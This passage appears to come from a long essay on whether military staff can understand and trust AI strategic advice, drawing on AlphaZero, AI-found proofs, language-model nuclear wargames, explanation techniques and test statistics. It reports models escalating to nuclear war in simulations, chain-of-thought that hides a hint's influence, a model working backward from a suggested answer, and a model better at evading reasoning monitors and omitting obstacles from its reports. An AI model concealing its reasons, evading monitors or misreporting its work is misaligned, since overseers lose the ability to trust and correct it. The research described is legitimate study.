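AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess entirely by self-play and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero had learned ideas that human players lack, and whether people could learn them.

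When AlphaZero looks ahead, it prefers one line of play and rejects others. Its network turns every position along the way into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, and looked for directions along which the preferred line always scored at least as high as the rejected one:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, respectively, and v is the direction. If AlphaZero chose a line because that line gave its pieces more room, v might measure room. Many directions can satisfy the condition, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps the concept simple.

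The researchers then discarded most of the concepts they found. To find ideas the program had learned late, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of the program, which seldom chose the same moves, could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers also compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and removed 27 per cent of the remaining concepts because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not describe them better than patterns from human games.

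Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Gukesh Dommaraju, who won the title the following year. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
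|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points, though the smallest gain amounts to one extra puzzle.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoked a black pawn into advancing to attack it, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance looked trivial, but it weakened the black king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever. The same player had solved none of the four puzzles on the concept behind this move before studying, and solved two of four afterwards.

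Another concept involved giving up material to gain space. One player found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but missed it in a later one. Schut and colleagues judge that the player had not learned the idea, and suggest that learning it may simply take more examples.

"Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap" concludes that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", but its evidence does not support so broad a claim. The study tested grandmasters only on ideas that a weaker program had managed to learn, so it provides little evidence about ideas the program could not learn. It also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, so some of the players' improvement may have come from getting used to the program's style. On the other hand, the players had limited time and few examples, and some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their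 notes but chose a different one, so their scores may understate what they understood.

The researchers guess that the ideas were learnable because AlphaZero mostly uses notions that grandmasters already have. It gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it drops general rules more readily. Their guess seems right, since people often learn to weigh familiar things differently, even though it is hard.

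A harder case comes from the tables of perfect play for chess endings, which include a seven-piece win that takes more than 500 moves. Players can confirm in the tables that each move is right, but nobody has managed to summarize what the winning side is doing for most of them. This is the nearest thing in chess to an idea beyond human concepts, although the win may be hard to summarize simply because it is so long.

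### Games in which the enemy hides

Stratego players, unlike chess players, always start with incomplete information about the enemy, and commanders in war never have the full picture either. Each player secretly arranges an army of pieces with different ranks, and the opponent learns a piece's rank only when it fights. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, the first program to play the game as well as human experts. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash ranked third among players on Gravon, an online games platform. A later program, Ataraxos, was built with cheaper and more general methods. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that the same methods also produced the first superhuman player of Barrage Stratego, a quicker version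 with fewer pieces.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes similar work on an online game in which players raise armies and hunt for each other's general on a mostly hidden map. The program trained for seven days on four graphics chips and learned only from whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

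These results count against one argument that machine strategy would be alien to people. Martin thought that bluffing works because commanders share the same emotions, but the Stratego programs learned a game full of bluffing without feeling pride or fear. The results also weaken the idea that machines can master only games in which players see the whole board. But they measure how well the programs play, not whether people can understand their play. The two best Generals.io players still won 26 and 36 per cent of their games against the program, so its play was not too strange for people to counter.

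Hidden information does produce one kind of choice that is awkward to explain. DeepNash aims at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In games like this, that usually means choosing partly at random. Suppose a convoy can take a north road and deliver ten loads, or a south road and deliver five. The enemy can ambush only one road, and stops the convoy completely if it picks the right one. If the convoy goes north with probability p, it delivers on average

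5 × (1 − p) loads if the enemy waits in the north

10 × p loads if the enemy waits in the south

These are equal when p is 1/3, and the convoy then averages 3⅓ loads wherever the enemy waits. No other value of p guarantees as much. So the safest plan uses the better road only one day in three, which would surprise many officers. A staff could learn the reason in a few minutes. But if someone asks why the convoy went south today, the only true answer is that the dice came up that way. An army could justify the rule to a dead driver's family, but it could give no further reason for that particular trip.

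### What the proofs of 2026 show

The claim that machines only recombine old patterns is weakest in mathematics. Even there, it still looked defensible in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and notes that the model brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. But the model used existing tools. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Within weeks, human mathematicians had substantially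 improved on the result.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October, is harder to describe as recombination. The conjecture concerns large sets of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns. It holds that even when some values would satisfy 99 per cent of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1 per cent is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband and colleague Scott Aaronson published her first reactions on his blog (Aaronson 2026, *Podcast about the Topic*). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and called it "alien craziness". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to expose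 errors. She also found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

That was on the night of the release. By 30 October, Moshkovitz had studied the proof with several leading experts, including Subhash Khot, who made the conjecture, and with the help of GPT-6 Astra. She had given two whiteboard talks on it and was about to give a two-hour version in Austin. In the announcement she describes the main innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is decades old, so even this construction builds on a familiar idea, as most human inventions do. The proof had seemed alien, but she could now relate it to existing theory, and she thought a couple of its tricks were worth using elsewhere.

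A second case had the same outcome. In November, a research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

People can still come to understand a machine's original ideas, but somebody has to want to do the work. The program committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and it now requires each paper to come with a video in which an author explains the work. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, and a team as good as Moshkovitz's would need more than twenty years if it spent three weeks on each. When Aaronson wrote about the release a day later, apparently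 nobody had yet understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. It is therefore too early to say that none of them contains an idea people cannot grasp.

A proof is also unusually easy to study, because each step has to follow from earlier ones and a reader can check any line, which isn't possible with a war plan. And people had chosen the problems for the machine, whereas a strategist has to decide which problem to solve. In August, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. The October proofs have made that remark partly out of date, but they too answered questions that people had asked.

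### Language models in simulated crises

In 2021, Kenneth Payne expected strategy to need people for the rest of his life. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

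On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose one of thirty actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, and sometimes a random accident made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice through accidents and once because Gemini chose it. No model picked any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when losing. Deadlines mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight when there was a time limit.

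The play included surprises. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for eighteen turns, and Gemini came to rely on its restraint. As the deadline approached, Gemini forecast a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear strike, which an accident then turned into all-out war. A reader of the transcript can easily follow why GPT-5.2 launched the strike. It was about to lose anyway, and it had written that conventional forces were unlikely to win back the territory.

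Payne concludes that the models reasoned in ways that students of international relations would recognise. They wrote about credibility, reputation and windows of opportunity, much as Schelling and other Cold War strategists did. This is his own judgement from reading the transcripts afterwards, and a model's written reasoning may not match what produced its choice. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then carried on as before.

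The finding also offers only limited reassurance. Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about nuclear strategy, so they were likely to sound like human strategists. A system trained by self-play in a war simulator would better test Kissinger's fear, but Payne's games did not include one. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested.

Later experiments suggest that the rules of the game explain much of the violence. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let AI players set their own aims and describe their moves freely in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players found a way out of the crisis, and did so again after the researchers gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, it went to nuclear war. Panda and Reddie (2026), in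 *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, instead blame training texts that contain far more escalation than restraint. League and Dawson admit that they ran each version too few times to tell which explanation is right.

The way a question is framed can also change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study would consider the same decision as a move in an academic game. A model's play in a simulation may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it would give in a military headquarters.

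Much of the behaviour in these experiments is hard to predict, which is easy to confuse with being hard to understand. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar unpredictability in simulations from 2024, in which five older models all tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and without warning. A commander may fail to foresee a sudden escalation but still be able to understand it.

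Matlin (2026), in *Position*, has nearly the opposite worry to Kissinger's. He lists a failure of strategic imagination among the ways wargames run by language models can fail. He also notes that in open-ended games a model may both propose an action and determine its result. A plan could then look brilliant because the model acting as referee rated it convincing. Payne avoided this by using fixed rules to resolve each turn, but fixed rules leave less room for new ideas.

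### Months of study and an hour to decide

The findings can be sorted by what made them hard to follow and what it took to follow them.

| Finding | Kind of difficulty | What people needed |
|---|---|---|
| The chess concepts that grandmasters learned | Unfamiliar | AlphaZero's calculations and a few examples, with partial success |
| Very long chess endings | Too long to follow, and perhaps beyond human concepts | Nobody has yet found a useful summary |
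| Random choices in games with hidden information | Unfamiliar | A short calculation, in simple cases |
| The answer to Erdős's problem | Unfamiliar | Weeks, for specialists |
| The Unique Games proof | Unfamiliar, and at first too long to follow | About three weeks, for leading experts with AI help |
| Language models' play in nuclear crises | Mostly familiar, though hard to predict | Minutes for each turn |

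None of these examples is clearly beyond human concepts, which counts against the strongest version of Kissinger's argument but does not refute it. An idea that nobody could grasp would be hard to recognise, because it would look like luck or a mistake unless it kept succeeding. People can detect such an idea in chess or mathematics, where a game ends in a win or a loss and a computer can check a proof, but in war they might never find out.

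The table gives more support to Hill and Blair's weaker claim that people will not understand the most creative advice in time. An hour is enough to understand some things. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words in all, or roughly 1,200 for each side on each turn, which an officer could read in five minutes. The two missing facts about Simpson's tank would take a few seconds to read. But even the best staff would not understand an idea like the one in the Unique Games proof within an hour.

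Leaders in a crisis also have less than an hour of real attention to give. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information when the stakes are highest. A system that answered every question with another ten pages would add to the overload, even if each page were clear.

An idea takes much less time to understand once somebody else has worked it out. Experts took weeks to understand the Unique Games proof, but Moshkovitz could then outline it to other specialists in two hours. In peacetime, an army could likewise collect its planning system's oddest recommendations from exercises, give officers months to work out why they succeeded, and teach the results at staff college. Commanders would then meet fewer plans that were wholly new to them. The critics' rule would also be less of a handicap,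 because somebody would more often have an explanation ready.

### Why war is a harder case

This kind of study works well in chess because the researchers had thousands of positions to choose from and could give each grandmaster several examples of the same idea. Wars, as Lindsay noted, supply few comparable examples, and that limits what both officers and machines can learn. Simulators can supply more, but officers would then be learning what works in the simulator. The same shortage limits self-play, so machines may develop fewer superhuman ideas about war than about chess.

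Aims are also less certain in war than in chess. A grandmaster who cannot understand a move still knows it is meant to win. In the earlier example of the two frigates and the trade office, the staff may not know whether the advice is an ingenious way to serve the government's aim or a good way to serve a slightly different one. A system told to end the war quickly might give up a port that the government would have fought another year to keep. League and Dawson's players went from compromise to nuclear war when one side received a new objective. A plan can therefore baffle people because its reasoning is too clever for them or because it serves an aim they never agreed to, and the two cases look the same from the outside.

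A new idea in chess keeps its value because the rules stay the same, but an enemy in war can change the conditions by finding a new ally, flooding a valley or jamming a frequency that everyone had relied on. If a staff needs three months to understand why a type of plan works and the enemy adapts to it in six weeks, the plan will be out of date before the staff understands it. The machine may be out of date as well, because it trained on conditions that no longer hold. A commander who cannot follow its reasoning would have trouble telling whether a baffling recommendation is brilliant or based on those old conditions.

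## Whether a machine's reasons can be made visible

An explanation would help a commander understand and act on a baffling plan if it covered what the plan assumes, what would make it fail, and what it gives up. Simpson's tank plan assumes no enemy infantry are in the nearby streets. It fails if they arrive before the tank gets through, or if the enemy finishes digging in across the town. It exposes the crew to more danger than the infantry would have faced, and it makes the tank unavailable elsewhere that morning. A commander who knew this could send a patrol, set a time for calling off the attack, and ask whether another unit needed the tank more.

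The commander could do so without knowing how the system works. Wood and Rebera note that what counts as an explanation depends on the user and the task, and an engineer repairing the system would need a quite different one. Hill and Blair doubt that a machine could convey its full reasons in time, but the commander needs much less than the full reasons. She does need the explanation to be true, and if the army presents it as the system's own reasoning, it should also be faithful to that reasoning.

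### Highlighting the inputs that mattered

The simplest technique shows which parts of the input affected the result. Suppose a system reads twenty reports and gives the railway junction a score of 0.80 as a target. The staff remove one report, run the system again, and note how far the score falls:

effect of a report = score with all reports − score without that report

If the score drops from 0.80 to 0.35 without the report on munitions traffic, that report has an effect of 0.45. If it drops only to 0.79 without the weather forecast, the forecast has an effect of 0.01. The software can then shade the important reports on the screen. Faster versions of this method calculate how sharply the score would respond to a tiny change in each input, which avoids running the system twenty more times.

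The shading can mislead when reports overlap. If two agents both report the munitions traffic, removing either report alone may change nothing, in which case the software shades neither. The staff could remove reports in pairs or larger groups, but twenty reports make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in total. A ranking also doesn't show how the system used a report. The munitions traffic may have mattered because the trains supply the front, or because an explosion at the junction would block the line for longer.

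Researchers can test an explanation of a machine's behaviour by using it to predict what the machine will do when its input changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated such tests for language models. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function that picked a random number from 2 to 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", evidently caused the mistake, because when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

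A staff could test a planning system the same way, for instance by halving the munitions traffic in the input and checking whether the system still recommends the strike. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation of 5 to 15 experiments at one or two dollars. But the staff would learn only the effects of the changes it thought to try.

### Having the model write out its reasoning

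Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model writes the text one fragment at a time and uses each fragment as input for the next, so the text serves as scratch paper as well as a record. This is the most convenient kind of explanation for a commander, because it is in ordinary language and can cover assumptions, risks and rejected options. However, the text may omit whatever decided the answer.

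Researchers can't directly observe a model's true reasons, so they give it a known reason to choose an answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They kept only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Another model then judged whether the written reasoning disclosed the hint's influence. One question asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. A model correctly chose the Mississippian culture without the hint but switched to the Hohokam when given it. A response that mentioned respecting the professor's choice counted as faithful, while one that simply credited the Hohokam with building the mounds did not.

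DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the professor's influence in 59 per cent of such cases, compared with 7 per cent for a non-reasoning model built on the same base. The rate depended heavily on the hint. When a user's doubt ("Are you sure?") led a model to change its answer, the reasoning almost never mentioned the doubt as the cause.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Young then used the same design on 12 openly available models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 70 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across models. Models acknowledged a hint from a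 supposedly stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, but a reference to their own supposed earlier answer 36 per cent of the time.

These percentages are rough. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59, 39 and 75 per cent in the three experiments, which used different hints and judges. Young's two methods of judging gave overall rates of 70 and 83 per cent for the same responses.

It also matters whether the commander reads the models' working or only their answers. In a keyword count, Young found that the working mentioned the hint in about 88 per cent of cases, but the answers shown to the user did so in only about 29 per cent. Answers are shorter, which may account for part of the gap, but a commander who read only the answers would still miss most of the disclosures.

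In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models signs of a person's views, either in the request itself or in material such as emails and notes that a software tool had fetched. Every model was less likely to record a decision to tailor its answer when the signs came through the tool than when they were in the request, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Every model was also less likely to record it when it had to infer the person's view than when a summary stated it. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often. A planning system with access to a commander's messages might favour tanks because she does, and leave no sign of this in its reasoning.

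*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model's failure to mention a hint does not prove its account unfaithful, because a step-by-step narrative cannot include everything a network does. The objection has some merit, since an officer's honest account also leaves things out. But in these tests the omitted hint had changed the answer, and anyone relying on the answer would want to know about it.

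Models seem to leave hints out of their written working mainly when the hints are easy to use. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with hints that ranged from obvious to complicated. In 21,272 runs, the model could not have used the hint without written working, and in all but three of these the working showed the main steps or mentioned the hint. An automated monitor caught 99.3 per cent of all the runs that used a hint, including many in which the model never acknowledged it.

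A campaign plan probably takes more reasoning than a model can do without writing it down, so the main steps should appear in the text. The text will become a less reliable guide to the model's reasoning if models learn to solve longer problems without writing out the steps, or to write in ways that monitors misread. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

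Written reasoning can also be worse than the answer it leads to. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases in which a model made a mistake in a written step and later corrected it without noting the correction. A staff officer who spotted such a mistake might reject a sound plan. A self-play system like AlphaZero produces no written reasoning. An army could have a language model write reasons for such a system's plans, but those reasons would be guesses about how the system chose the plans.

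### Tracing the computation

Researchers can also look inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A single unit in a network often serves several unrelated purposes, so they trained a substitute network with 30 million parts, called features. Many of these features stand for one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For each prompt, their software draws a diagram of which features are active and how strongly each one raises or lowers the others. The researchers cut the diagram down to its main parts, label them by hand, and form a hypothesis about the steps the model took.

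The researchers then tested the hypothesis on the original model. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the diagram showed Texas as an intermediate step. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

The best-known example is a sum. The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. Inside the network, one path estimated the size of the total while another worked out only its last digit:

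rough path: about 36 + about 60 → about 92

last-digit path: a number ending in 6 + a number ending in 9 → a number ending in 5

combined: near 92 and ending in 5 → 95

The last-digit path works like a memorised addition table. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens to get 9. They traced the answer in that conversation too, and found the same two paths.

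Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but it learned to do sums through adjustments to its weights that made its answers more accurate. Nothing in training forced its explanations to match its methods, so it could give a false account of its steps without intending to deceive. A model that has read thousands of staff papers could likewise justify a plan the way officers do, regardless of how it had produced the plan.

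Tracing can also reveal that a model has worked backwards from a suggested answer. In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, and the prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this, but the diagram showed that it had divided 4 by five. If a commander tells a system which plan she prefers, it might construct an argument for that plan in the same way.

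A medical example comes closer to what she needs. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and the model suggested asking about her vision. The diagram contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits those other disorders. In this case, tracing showed both the model's unstated assumption and the main alternative to it.

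But the method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of the computation. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, and military orders are far longer.

Newer tools automate more of this work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. Karvonen and colleagues tested it along with two other tools. They had an AI model read a conversation and predict whether a change to the prompt would alter another model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the predictions. The sentences usually mentioned both the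 changed part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect. In other studies, the same kinds of tool have helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues excluded experiments that alter a model's internal activity, such as swapping Texas for California, so their result does not count against those.

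No technique reliably supplies everything the commander needs:

| Technique | What the plan assumes | What would make it fail | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | Which reports mattered, but not what the system inferred from them | Changes to the input that the staff think to test | Nothing, unless the staff also compare scores for other plans |
| Written reasoning | Assumptions in plain language, though perhaps not the ones that decided the plan | The risks that the model lists | The alternatives that the model describes |
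| Traced computation | Some unstated assumptions, for short prompts | Sometimes a faulty step, such as an argument that runs backwards | Sometimes a rival conclusion that was also active |

### The double standard

Defenders of machine advice can reply that people do not know how they reach their decisions either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. This is much like the hint test, with people in place of models. Wood and Rebera hold that an experienced officer may see what a situation requires in a way that no rule captures. Wood also compares the users of opaque systems to dog handlers, whose animals cannot explain themselves at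 all. If armies accept such judgments from people and dogs, they may be applying a double standard when they reject a machine's advice because nobody can trace its computation.

One possible difference between people and machines is that people share concepts. An officer can often guess what would influence a colleague, even if the colleague's own account is wrong, because the two have similar training and fears. A machine may take unfamiliar steps even to add two numbers. But language models learn from human writing, and many of the features that Lindsey and colleagues found represented familiar things. The difference is larger for systems trained by self-play, although grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas.

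An inquiry can also cross-examine a general, pressing her on contradictions and comparing her answers with her messages and her staff's memories. This works badly with language models, since a user's doubt alone can change a model's answer without the new answer mentioning the doubt. But investigators can give a machine the same situation thirty times, change one fact, and see whether the recommendation changes, which they could never do with a general. If the army has kept the inputs and the exact version of the software, a machine may be easier to examine than a person.

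The prospect of punishment gives an officer a reason to tell an inquiry the truth, but also a reason to lie if the truth would convict her. Nobody can punish a machine in Sparrow's sense, though developers can train it to be more or less candid. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o grade pairs of responses, it strongly favoured the ones that did not mention the hint's influence, so training a model on such grades would reward concealment.

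It is a double standard to insist on seeing a machine's whole process before using its advice, because no human adviser could meet that demand. The charge of a double standard is weaker when the concern is who is accountable for a reason. Nobody is committed to a reason that a model writes until a person adopts it, whereas an officer who gives a reason for an order commits herself to it, even if she worked it out afterwards, and others can hold her to it the next time.

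### Checking the plan instead of the machine

A commander can adopt a reason without knowing whether the machine used it. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 was unfaithful, but anyone can use it to confirm that the answer is 95. If a system justifies the tank plan by saying the streets are empty, a patrol can check. Whether that fact influenced the system makes no difference to the crew's safety.

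This works only if the claims people confirm are enough to support the plan. For the railway strike, a system might write that munitions pass through the junction and that the enemy would need two weeks to reroute them. The staff could confirm both claims from photographs and timetables. But other junctions carry more munitions, so the claims would not show why the army should strike this one and kill twelve people. The explanation would also have to compare the junctions, and the staff would have to confirm the comparison. The commander could then tell the workers' families her own reason for the strike.

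False claims are easier to catch than omissions. The staff could confirm every sentence about the junction without noticing that the enemy might take the strike for the start of an invasion. Mowshowitz reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. An army could ask a separate team or a different system to argue against each plan and look for omissions. That takes time, and it helps only if officers do not accept arguments just because they read well.

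Faithfulness still matters for predicting where a system will go wrong. Someone who believed the schoolbook account would expect mistakes mainly in sums that involve carrying. With the method the researchers found, a poor estimate could also spoil sums that don't. For 31 + 52, an estimate of 76 and a last digit of 3 would give 73 instead of 83. Such predictions would be valuable to an army that wants to decide in advance which plans to trust, though one that checks every plan afresh can do without them.

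Independent checking might therefore reduce opacity of significance but not opacity of process. A staff that has confirmed a complete argument for a plan knows what the plan could achieve and why it should work, even if nobody knows how the network arrived at it. Tracing could have the opposite result if it showed every step that led to a recommendation but not what the recommendation was good for.

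The staff might still be wrong about the purpose. Suppose the system that advised withdrawing two frigates and reopening a trade office explains both steps as a way to reassure the rival. The staff find this convincing, and the government agrees. But the system may have favoured the plan for a slightly different aim, such as ending the war sooner. The staff would then understand a good argument for the plan without knowing what aim the system's later advice would serve. If its next recommendations no longer helped reassure the rival, the staff would have a reason to stop and ask why.

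Strategy also depends on claims that nobody can check in time. A patrol can report on a street within the hour, but a claim that a rival will see the withdrawal of two frigates as a concession is a forecast. The staff can compare it with their own judgement and the rival's past behaviour, but they cannot confirm it until the frigates have gone.

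## Whether a tested record can stand in for understanding

When a military staff cannot confirm the reasons for a system's plan before the decision is due, the system's past success may be the best remaining ground for trusting it. People often rely on past success in this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

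The philosopher Alex London uses these examples to defend opaque AI in medicine. He argues that medical explanations are often less reliable than the results of trials. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. They could explain the operation, but clinical trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that where people know little about causes, more people will die if they prefer systems they can explain to more accurate ones.

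Theories of war are hardly more secure than theories of cancer, so the argument is worth considering for war too. But London says regulators should allow a system only for the specific tasks it has been tested on. London also wants testers to look for the circumstances in which it fails, compare it with existing practice, and keep checking it once it is in use. An army would have to meet similar conditions to use such a system for strategy.

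### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 such trials.

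Drug researchers plan studies around this rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none had developed liver trouble, the researchers could have been 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

An army that ran one full exercise a week would need almost six years to reach 300 trials and 58 years to reach 3,000. If one plan in twenty is surprising, as in the earlier example of 1,000 test plans, 300 clean trials include only fifteen surprising plans. Fifteen clean trials are compatible with a failure rate on such plans as high as 18 per cent.

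The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that anyone told a treatment caused no harm should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, in how many patients, and for how long. Suppose a navy withdraws two frigates from a strait and a rival, encouraged by this, seizes an island three years later. Testers whose exercise ended after ten days would have counted the withdrawal as a success.

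### What counts as a trial of a strategy

Testing a gun that shoots down missiles is fairly simple. The crew fires at a target drone, sees within seconds whether it hit, and can repeat the test the next day. A record of these tests can largely replace understanding, so the operator doesn't need to know how the radar tracks its target.

Military strategies are hard to test repeatedly under realistic conditions. Real wars are rare, and their outcomes also depend on luck and allies, so a win may not show that the strategy was good. Exercises don't involve the real enemy. A simulator can run 10,000 wars overnight, but every run relies on the same assumptions. If its designers wrongly assumed that people under bombardment turn against their government, an AI system trained in the simulator would learn that mistake, and tests in the same simulator would not reveal it.

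Human generals have limited records too. Armies regularly give wartime command to officers who have never held it before, relying on exercises, schooling and performance in junior posts. It would be unfair to demand a hundred victories only of machines. But a general's superiors can also ask why she expects her plan to work and judge her answer, so they do not depend entirely on her record.

### Opponents who look for the weak spot

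Go programs have far better records than any planning system could acquire. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by self-play and was much better than any human. Go players had used it for practice and analysis since 2019. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's weights.

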